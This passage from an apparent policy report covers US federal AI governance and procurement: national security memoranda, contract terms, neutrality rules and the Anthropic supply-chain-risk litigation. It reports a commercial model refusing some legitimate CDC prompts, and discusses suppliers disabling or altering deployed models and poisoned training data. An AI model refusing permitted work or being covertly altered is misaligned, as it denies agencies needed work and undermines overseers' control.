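| Banned uses | Nine, each described | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Defined, with a list and minimum practices | No definition; left to the new governance policy |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use, and independent evaluation where practicable | Testing required; methods to follow |
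| Officials | Chief AI officer and governance board in each agency | Commanders and agency heads; no mention of chief AI officers |
| Waivers | From safeguards, for up to a year, renewable; agencies publish the totals | For suppliers, for up to a year; agencies tell the White House |
| Control by suppliers | No rule in the framework | Suppliers must not be able to disable or alter systems without approval |
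| International aim | Build shared rules for AI | Study foreign AI and work with allies against threats |
| Classified material | Annex | New annex |

Some of the framework's nine bans mostly restated existing law, such as the ban on unlawfully suppressing free speech. Those limits still hold, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law. The bigger change is that NSPM-11 omits three bans that went further. One barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The others barred them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. Other policies, some of them classified, may still impose similar limits.

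The old memorandum lapsed on June 5, but its replacement policy wasn't due until September 3. In between, officials had the general principles of NSPM-11 and whatever their own agency had written.

### Who decides at the Pentagon

Authority over a military AI system is divided by subject. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees technology, and the Chief Digital and AI Office arranges access to frontier models. The armed services build and run many of the systems. The chief information officer sets the rules for software and networks.

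An October pilot shows how these offices divide responsibility. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the deputy secretary ordered the use of AI tools to help decide which documents should be classified. The secretary of the Air Force runs the pilot and has 180 days to deliver a limited version. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it. The chief information officer helps with cybersecurity and expanding the system, and the research and engineering office works on technical solutions. If a tool wrongly marked a document as unclassified, the Air Force would have to fix it, and the intelligence under secretary might have to change the policy.

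The form of a rule affects how closely people follow it. The Pentagon chief information officer's instruction on software has been in force since September 8. It bars staff from putting non-public information into a generative AI tool unless the tool is approved and runs on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. By contrast, the department's six principles for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of them, told reporters that they are "not a department instruction".

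Her team surveyed officials on ten projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the results may not apply to the others. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, a shortage that would affect every project. The GAO recommended defining the overseeing office's responsibilities more clearly.

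Officials above the department also make some decisions. A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed NSPM-12, which covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems under a chair from the National Security Council staff, as ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* explains. The committee sets baseline security requirements for every agency that owns a national security system. The director of the National Security Agency can issue emergency directives when a serious threat emerges.

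### Who decides at the Energy Department

The energy secretary is responsible for the Genesis Mission within the Department of Energy, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs it. The president's science and technology adviser coordinates the other agencies. Laboratory directors run the experiments. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous part of the department, manages nuclear weapons work and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

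Open science and weapons work may share the Genesis platform, because NSPM-11 directs the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through it. NSPM-12 also applies to contractors that operate national security systems for an agency, according to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). A contractor-run laboratory could therefore fall outside M-25-21's definition of an agency and still have to meet the security rules for classified work.

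The executive order that launched Genesis mostly tells the energy secretary to write rules for access, and leaves their content to him. He has to cover four subjects:

- **User vetting.** Users and outside collaborators need vetting and authorisation to "the highest standards".
- **Data access.** Outside collaborators must follow uniform procedures that respect classification, privacy and export controls. Standard agreements are to cover the sharing of data and models.
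- **Intellectual property.** Policies must settle ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for discoveries from experiments that AI directs.
- **Cybersecurity.** The platform has to meet federal standards, including those for supply chains, and outside collaborators must meet standards of their own.

The White House set no deadline for the vetting procedures or the intellectual property policies. LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out that the order left open who could use the platform, how the department would vet users, and whether the platform would serve all of science or mainly national security.

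Ownership could also cause disputes. Suppose a university team uses a company's model to direct a robot at a national laboratory, and the robot makes a valuable battery material. The university, the company and the laboratory's operator could each claim a share. They could reach an agreement much more easily before the experiment than after the discovery.

### One model in three uses

Suppose that three offices use the same commercial language model:

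| Use | Rules | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing new alloys at a contractor-run laboratory | Genesis access rules; probably not M-25-21 | Vet users, control data, agree on ownership |
| Ranking grant applications for the Energy Department | M-25-21, probably as high-impact | Follow the seven practices; an official signs for the risk |
| Summarising secret reports for a military command | NSPM-11, NSPM-12 and Pentagon policy | Test the system, prevent supplier shutdown, obey surveillance law |

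The alloy project looks like research, but the research exemption would no longer apply if the department wanted the laboratory to turn its alloy agent into a tool for the department's own use. Under M-25-21, the agent would then be presumed high-impact if it controlled dangerous robots or handled hazardous chemicals. Berkeley Lab's Accelerator Assistant is a harder case because physicists use it for experiments, but it also helps operate a government facility. If the alloy is for a warhead, the data will probably be classified, which makes the computer system a national security system.

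Ranking grant applications isn't research, even though the applicants are scientists. The dispute is over whether the ranking is a principal basis for the decision. If the model discards 700 of 1,000 applications and a panel reads the other 300, the panel chooses all the winners, but the ranking alone decides the outcome for the 700. If panellists instead read every application and use the ranking only to break ties, the department could reasonably say that the ranking mattered only for the ties.

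The department would do better to treat the ranking as high-impact. A programme manager might also argue that a research grant isn't a "critical" government benefit, which would keep the ranking off the list of presumed high-impact uses. But the general definition also covers access to "other programs", and a Genesis award of $500,000 or more is a material benefit to a small team. The department could first try the model on last year's applications, where a mistake wouldn't deprive anyone of a grant.

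The command's summaries are the clearest case because the network is classified. An officer there might also use the model on an unclassified network to translate an interview with a foreign port official, and then decide where a ship should dock. If that network directly enables a military mission, NSPM-11 applies. Otherwise M-25-21 applies, and it presumes that translation is high-impact when the conversation directly informs an agency's decision. M-25-21 exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices, so an officer in one of those agencies could translate the same interview on the same network without following them.

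## Choosing a way to buy and writing the standard contract terms

Once officials know which rules apply, they need a legal way to obtain the system. US agencies have five main routes, which differ mostly in how far people outside the buying office can question the price or the choice of supplier.

| Route | When it suits | Oversight it keeps | Oversight it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | The agency can describe what it needs | Competition, challenges by losing bidders, standard clauses | Little, though commercial products get lighter price checks |
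| Other transaction agreement | A prototype whose design will change | Competition where practicable | Most procurement rules and most challenges |
| Government-wide discount agreement | Many agencies want the same finished product | The rules of the underlying contract | Often, a competition based on the agency's own needs |
| Purchase through an integrator | The model is one part of a larger system | The rules of the integrator's contract | Direct dealings with the model's developer |
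| Laboratory research partnership | Both sides contribute to research | Approval by the laboratory and its department | Price competition and challenges |

### The five routes in practice

An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook for purchases. The agency publishes its requirements and the factors on which it will judge bids, and a losing bidder can challenge the award at the GAO or in a federal court. This process works well for buying 5,000 licences to an existing product, but badly when the agency doesn't yet know what a model can do for it, because a large change to the requirements can force a new competition.

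Other transaction agreements avoid most of those rules. The Defense Department can use one for a prototype if, for example, a company that does little traditional defence work plays a significant part. The two sides can then negotiate intellectual property, payment and changes much as private companies do. The GAO hears only narrow complaints about these agreements, mainly about whether the department was entitled to use one. The larger loss of oversight can come after a successful prototype. If the department held a competition for the prototype, it can then award a much larger production order to the same company without another competition.

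AI companies have reasons to like other transactions. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms. They saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and wanted quick awards and terms they could revise as work went on. Bowne recommended greater use of other transactions, but his evidence doesn't show that the government gets better systems or prices this way.

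The July 2025 awards to Anthropic and OpenAI took this form. The department committed only about $2 million of the $200 million ceiling in OpenAI's agreement at signing. A flexible form made sense because the department had left the missions open. But open missions make it hard to judge whether a prototype succeeded, and the department can skip the next competition only if it did.

The department's May 2026 agreements brought eight firms onto classified networks for any lawful operational use. The department wanted several suppliers partly to depend less on any one of them, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech site summarising a BBC report. But a command that has built its software around one model can't easily switch to another, so having eight suppliers doesn't guarantee competition.

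The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the whole government, negotiates discounts that many agencies can use. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. An agency can start quickly and at almost no cost. But at that price an agency has little reason to compare products, and by the time the regular price returns, its staff may have a year of saved prompts and habits tied to ChatGPT.

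Integrators sell models inside larger products. Palantir's software and data agreement with the Army, for example, is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. One company is then responsible for making the parts work together, which suits a system like Maven. But the agency may not see a separate price for the model, and it learns only what the developer is willing to share about the model with the integrator.

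A large integrator can also become the automatic choice. Federal News Network's *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026) describes a memo of August 4 in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed up to $244 million to Palantir through March 2027. Feinberg praised the company's work on delays in weapons production but named no contracts. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the memo pointed to a purchase without competition and didn't mention the competition rules. A defence official called the memo a planning directive and said the department routinely issues similar ones for other companies.

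Laboratories can also work with a company without paying it, under a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment or data, and the company contributes people, technology or money. These agreements suit research that neither could easily do alone, such as adapting a model to fusion data. Because the laboratory isn't buying anything, competitors can't offer a lower price or challenge an award.

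In December 2025 the Energy Department announced Genesis Mission agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. These were memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together. A laboratory that wants to pay for a service or settle who owns a discovery needs a further agreement. Free access to a company's product during the research can help the company win later purchases, because the laboratory's staff will already know the product.

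### Data rights, portability and lock-in

An agency is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the agency stays even if a rival is better. OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued on the same day as M-25-21, sets out how agencies should avoid this. It applies to solicitations issued since autumn 2025, but not to national security systems.

Vought wants agencies to open their AI purchases to competition and to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. These aims can conflict if the best bid is foreign. Contracts must settle who owns what, and must bar the supplier from using the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent. To be able to change suppliers, agencies ask for clear prices and licences, data and models that they can move, and help passing knowledge to the next supplier. These are instructions to agencies, so they bind a supplier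 only once a contracting officer has written them into the contract.

Some parts of an AI system are much easier to move to a new supplier than others. An agency can copy its documents, saved prompts and test questions in ordinary file formats. Software that connects the model to agency databases usually needs rewriting. If a supplier has fine-tuned its model for the agency (trained it further on the agency's data), the agency can normally take the data but not the tuned model. Prompts that staff spent a year refining may work poorly with a different model. A contract clause that promises only "data export" therefore covers the parts that are easiest to move.

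The Defense Department published its strategies for intellectual property in AI in August 2025. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the department wants the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life. A developer of frontier models is unlikely to sell rights that broad, since it sells the same model to other customers. The department has a better chance of owning the data, tests and connecting software that it paid for.

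GSA wrote many of these aims into a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies to GSA purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and will receive or produce government data. The government owns its data and anything built specifically for it, while the supplier keeps the underlying model, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The supplier can't train on government data unless the contract authorises it, and must delete the data when the contract ends unless told otherwise. If the system works through several steps, as an agent does, the supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps. The supplier must also report security incidents within 72 hours.

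Suppliers also have seven days to report a material change, such as one that makes the model more biased or weakens its safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that integrators may be responsible for a model they don't control and may depend on its developer for the information they have to report. The clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, a limit Nvidia had argued for. Before bidding, an integrator should therefore get the developer to promise to report such changes.

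### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

Other terms cover the content of a model's answers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only LLMs that comply with two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers don't intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma. The stated purpose is reliable output for the government, free from hidden social agendas.

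Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, known as M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements. Agencies must request at least the following from anyone who offers them an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
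- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if the use calls for it, as a chatbot for the public might, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, bias test results, the kinds of output that filters block and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, if they can avoid it. He exempted models under free open-source licences, though agencies should still check them. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

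Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as fairly limited, because it bans no model and mainly requires disclosure. The disclosure requirement favours companies with large compliance departments. Big developers already publish most of the documents, but a small developer may lack the staff to write them even if its model is balanced.

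Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. John Tenaglia, who directs contracting policy at the Defense Department, issued its templates on October 20. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates, which are a memo in which the office that needs the model selects the documents to request, standard text for solicitations, and standard text for contracts. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House rules mandatory but let each part of the department tailor the wording to the risk.

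The templates also set up a procedure for disputed answers. The department sends a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. The contractor need not have fixed the problem by then. A developer might be able to change the model's instructions within the deadline, but retraining could take longer. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department has grounds to terminate for default if the contractor refuses to correct a violation.

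Trump's executive order makes the supplier pay the cost of decommissioning the model after such a termination. GSA's clause limits that liability to 25 per cent of the value of the affected purchase order.

M-26-04 exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The Vanguard USA pointed out that Harper's report didn't say how the templates treat such systems. Hegseth's January strategy directed the CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a main criterion for buying. A commentator quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

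There is no agreed way to measure neutrality. Vought mentions testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a carbon tax and the best case against it, then compare the length, tone and quality of the answers. This would catch a model that argues one side and refuses to argue the other. But somebody has to choose the topics, and a model that gives equal weight to a well-supported claim and a weak one might pass as neutral but fail at truth-seeking. LLMs can also answer the same question differently each time, so a fair contract would specify how many times to ask each question and how many bad answers count as a violation.

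Opinions on the rules differ. A commentator in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) welcomed M-26-04 as "enforceable governance" that rewards disciplined suppliers, though he saw risks in how agencies might implement it. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller firms. In August, EPIC (2026) and three other civil society groups asked GSA to drop the principles from its draft clause, calling them ill-defined.

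GSA largely did so. According to Will, the final clause mostly avoids the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgments. The supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. The supplier therefore has a lighter duty but is less protected if an official dislikes an answer.

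Truth-seeking is easier to check. A laboratory could test each model on 500 questions from its own field and count the wrong answers, including confident answers to questions that nobody can yet answer.

### What the Software Acquisition Pathway leaves out

Most of these terms depend on someone in the programme office thinking of them early enough. The Defense Department's main process for planning software programmes is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which dates from 2020. An office that follows it first writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, and then delivers software in short cycles. The office still has to choose a type of agreement, such as an ordinary contract or an other transaction.

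In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the guidance tells an office enough when the software is AI. They invented two programmes and took them through the same planning steps. One is a targeting tool that combines images, radar and signals intelligence, recommends targets to a person and must work in the field with poor connections. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. Because the steps are the same, a gap in the guidance that appears only for the targeting tool probably comes from the AI.

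The guidance was rated "explicit", "partial" or "absent" on each of five concerns. "Explicit" means the guidance gives a direct instruction, "partial" means it is relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" means it offers nothing meaningful.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum content on the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
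| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate CDAO guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Support after delivery | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to confirm that people can override the tool |

For the flight planner, the guidance was generally sufficient on all five. Its inputs, such as weather reports, already have owners and update schedules, and testers can check a route against known rules.

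If the tool recommends a wrong target, the traceability gap may leave the office unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned training data, a tampered model or a fault in the code, or which earlier version it could safely restore. The missing triggers may also lead an office to treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the tests the model needs.

The rating for support is probably too high. Lugo and Davis based much of it on M-25-22, which supports agency control of test data, a return to earlier versions of a system, and performance standards for new versions. But M-25-22 doesn't apply to national security systems, and a targeting tool would almost certainly be part of one. An office that knew about those terms could still copy them voluntarily.

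One researcher with experience in defence acquisition assigned all the ratings, so another expert might rate some concerns differently. The study covers written guidance for hypothetical programmes, and a capable office may fill the gaps in that guidance itself. Lugo and Davis say their findings may apply less to simpler deployments such as GenAI.mil. They recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with a required annex on training data and stated triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an earlier version and renewed approval.

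### Comparing two bids

Suppose the Energy Department wants to give 5,000 staff an AI assistant for three years to search research records. Company A charges $10 per user per month and company B charges $20. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Cost over three years | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $1.80 million | $3.60 million |
| Testing before launch | $0.90 million | $0.40 million |
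| Integration | $1.60 million | $0.70 million |
| Retesting after updates | $0.60 million | $0.15 million |
| Exit | $1.10 million | $0.30 million |
| **Total** | **$6.00 million** | **$5.15 million** |

B's licences cost $1.8 million more than A's, but B's bid is $850,000 cheaper overall. A supplies only the minimum documents, so the department must do more of the testing itself, and A's product needs custom connections to the record systems. A also replaces its model every three months, which means 12 rounds of retesting at $50,000 each, while B lets customers keep a version for a year and so needs only three. When the contract ends, B exports the records, prompts and settings in a standard format, whereas with A, staff would have to rebuild much of what they had set up.

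More users or a longer period of use could reverse the result. Above about 7,400 users, the savings on A's licences outweigh its other costs. With 5,000 users, the department would have to keep the system for almost five years before A became cheaper. But if A's $10 is an introductory price that doubles after the first year, its three-year total rises to $7.2 million.

Under GSA's clause, the department could recover only part of the $1.1 million cost of leaving A. If the department terminated a $1.8 million order for cause, A would owe at most $450,000 towards decommissioning. If the contract expired, the department would pay the full cost unless it had negotiated better terms.

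The department can count these costs only if the solicitation tells bidders that it will. The department could give both companies the same test questions, ask each for a fixed price to export everything when the contract ends, and have each export 1,000 sample records before the award. Staff could then try to load each company's records into the other's product.

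## Deciding who may restrict how the government uses a model

A contract for a model also has to specify what staff may do with it. Since autumn 2025 the Department of Defense has wanted to be free to use models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out two uses, and the department banned Anthropic's products in response. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the department could impose the ban.

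### Four kinds of limit

A contract can allow every lawful use, prohibit particular uses, or restate specific laws and policies as conditions of use. A developer can also train its model to refuse certain requests or put filters around it. Many agreements combine these approaches.

| Limit | What it permits | Who interprets it | What happens in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Everything the law allows | Government lawyers, and a court if somebody can sue | The use continues; the supplier can decline the next contract |
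| Contractual exclusion | Everything except the named uses | Both parties, and a court if they can't agree | They negotiate, go to court or part ways |
| Limit built into the model | Whatever the model will do | The developer, in advance | The model refuses; the user rephrases, changes model or asks for a new version |
| Reference to law or policy | Lawful uses that also meet the cited rules | Mostly government lawyers | The supplier can claim a breach of contract, if it learns of one |

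"Any lawful use" is the simplest contract term for staff, because the same rules apply whichever company's model they use. But the government initially decides what the law allows, and few outsiders learn enough about what happens on a classified network to challenge that decision.

An exclusion gives the supplier some control over how the government uses its model, but only if the supplier can find out about breaches. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts that the department sent to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. It also had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The exclusions therefore depended on the department choosing to follow them.

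Limits built into a model need no such cooperation, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A developer has to decide what a model will refuse before knowing who will ask and why, and a question about a dangerous virus looks much the same whether it comes from a health agency or someone else.

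If a contract requires staff to follow "applicable policy", a secretary who relaxes the policy also relaxes the contract. The old limit should survive if the contract instead cites the policy as it stood on a given date.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 award, while those exclusions were in place.

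In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

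Hegseth made the demand general policy in his AI strategy, a Department of War memo of January 9. He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the weapons exclusion was needed because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the consequences of a mistake. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

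Relations worsened because an Anthropic executive had asked one of the department's software vendors about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later cited the question as a reason for distrust, but he didn't identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

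Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was thus treating Claude as both a danger and a necessity. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

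Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed designations under two laws on March 3. On March 4, Anthropic received the notice, and Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

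### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break, then published parts of the text. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software.

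Amodei called that safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, but the weapons clause partly supports his complaint, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI replied to critics that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later relaxation wouldn't apply. If a court agreed, the clause would be stronger than it appears.

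Less is known about Google's terms. The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement permits any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly also states that the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the report is correct, Google has written limits similar to Anthropic's two but no way to insist on them. Public accounts don't show what side conditions, if any, the other companies in the May agreements obtained.

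### The California ruling

Anthropic went to court on March 9. It had to bring two cases because challenges to the two designations belong in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The designation before Lin rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She held that this refers to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its terms. She reasoned that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn in a negotiation.

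Lin also found the technical case weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. A new version has to pass the department's own tests first. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could do the same, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the department's distrust of Anthropic.

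Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law requires him to find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. He asserted the finding but discussed no alternatives. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

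On the Constitution, Lin ruled that:

- **The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment.** Hegseth's post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo said that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- **The government had denied the company due process under the Fifth Amendment.** Officials gave it no notice of their evidence and no chance to answer before they acted, and showed no urgency that would excuse this.

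The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic also argued that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, but Lin rejected this argument because the company hadn't developed it enough. She set the designation aside but left the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

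The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. This law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

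Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" doesn't require a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that what mattered was what it did to the product. National Law Review reports that the majority accepted Lin's reading of the other law as reasonable, because "adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility more clearly than "manipulate" does.

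By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved.

That reasoning conflates limits set by contract with limits set by training. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was a contract term that the company couldn't enforce technically, while training shapes what the model will do. A supplier whose contract had the same two exclusions but whose model never refused an order might have a better defence. But every developer trains its model to behave in particular ways, so it is hard to name one that doesn't "manipulate" its product in this sense.

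The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much, and its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban.
- **Due process.** The government had a legitimate need to act quickly, so a chance to object afterwards was enough.
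- **Free speech.** The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It hadn't retaliated during years of advocacy on AI safety, and kept negotiating after the company published calls for limits.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She relied on a standard rule of interpretation, that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor applies it in good faith.

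Most critics of the decision have taken her side. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. National Law Review points out that a software company could now count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, calls the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty.

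### Two rulings on the same events

The two readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, since both courts looked at what the same officials did during the same weeks, and one found retaliation while the other found a contract dispute.

The D.C. Circuit and Lin even drew opposite conclusions from the continued negotiations. The D.C. Circuit thought they suggested that the department wasn't punishing Anthropic for its views. Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage wouldn't have told the company that a deal was close. Michael's email is strong evidence for her on that point, but it doesn't settle the motive, because he could have been using the designation to get the contract term rather than to silence the company. Hegseth's ultimatum was also about that term, and he didn't ask Amodei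 to stop talking to the press. On the other hand, nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the argument became public, even though the exclusions were much older.

Neither court has to follow the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 order as an active requirement, despite Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation. A defence contractor therefore still can't use Claude in its work for the department. It may be unclear whether the restriction covers, for example, a payroll tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products to be safe.

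Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* lists its four arguments:

1. The majority stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors until it presumptively covers every government contractor.
2. Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond.
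3. The ruling conflicts with the circuit's own decisions on due process.
4. The majority ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

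### The case for government control

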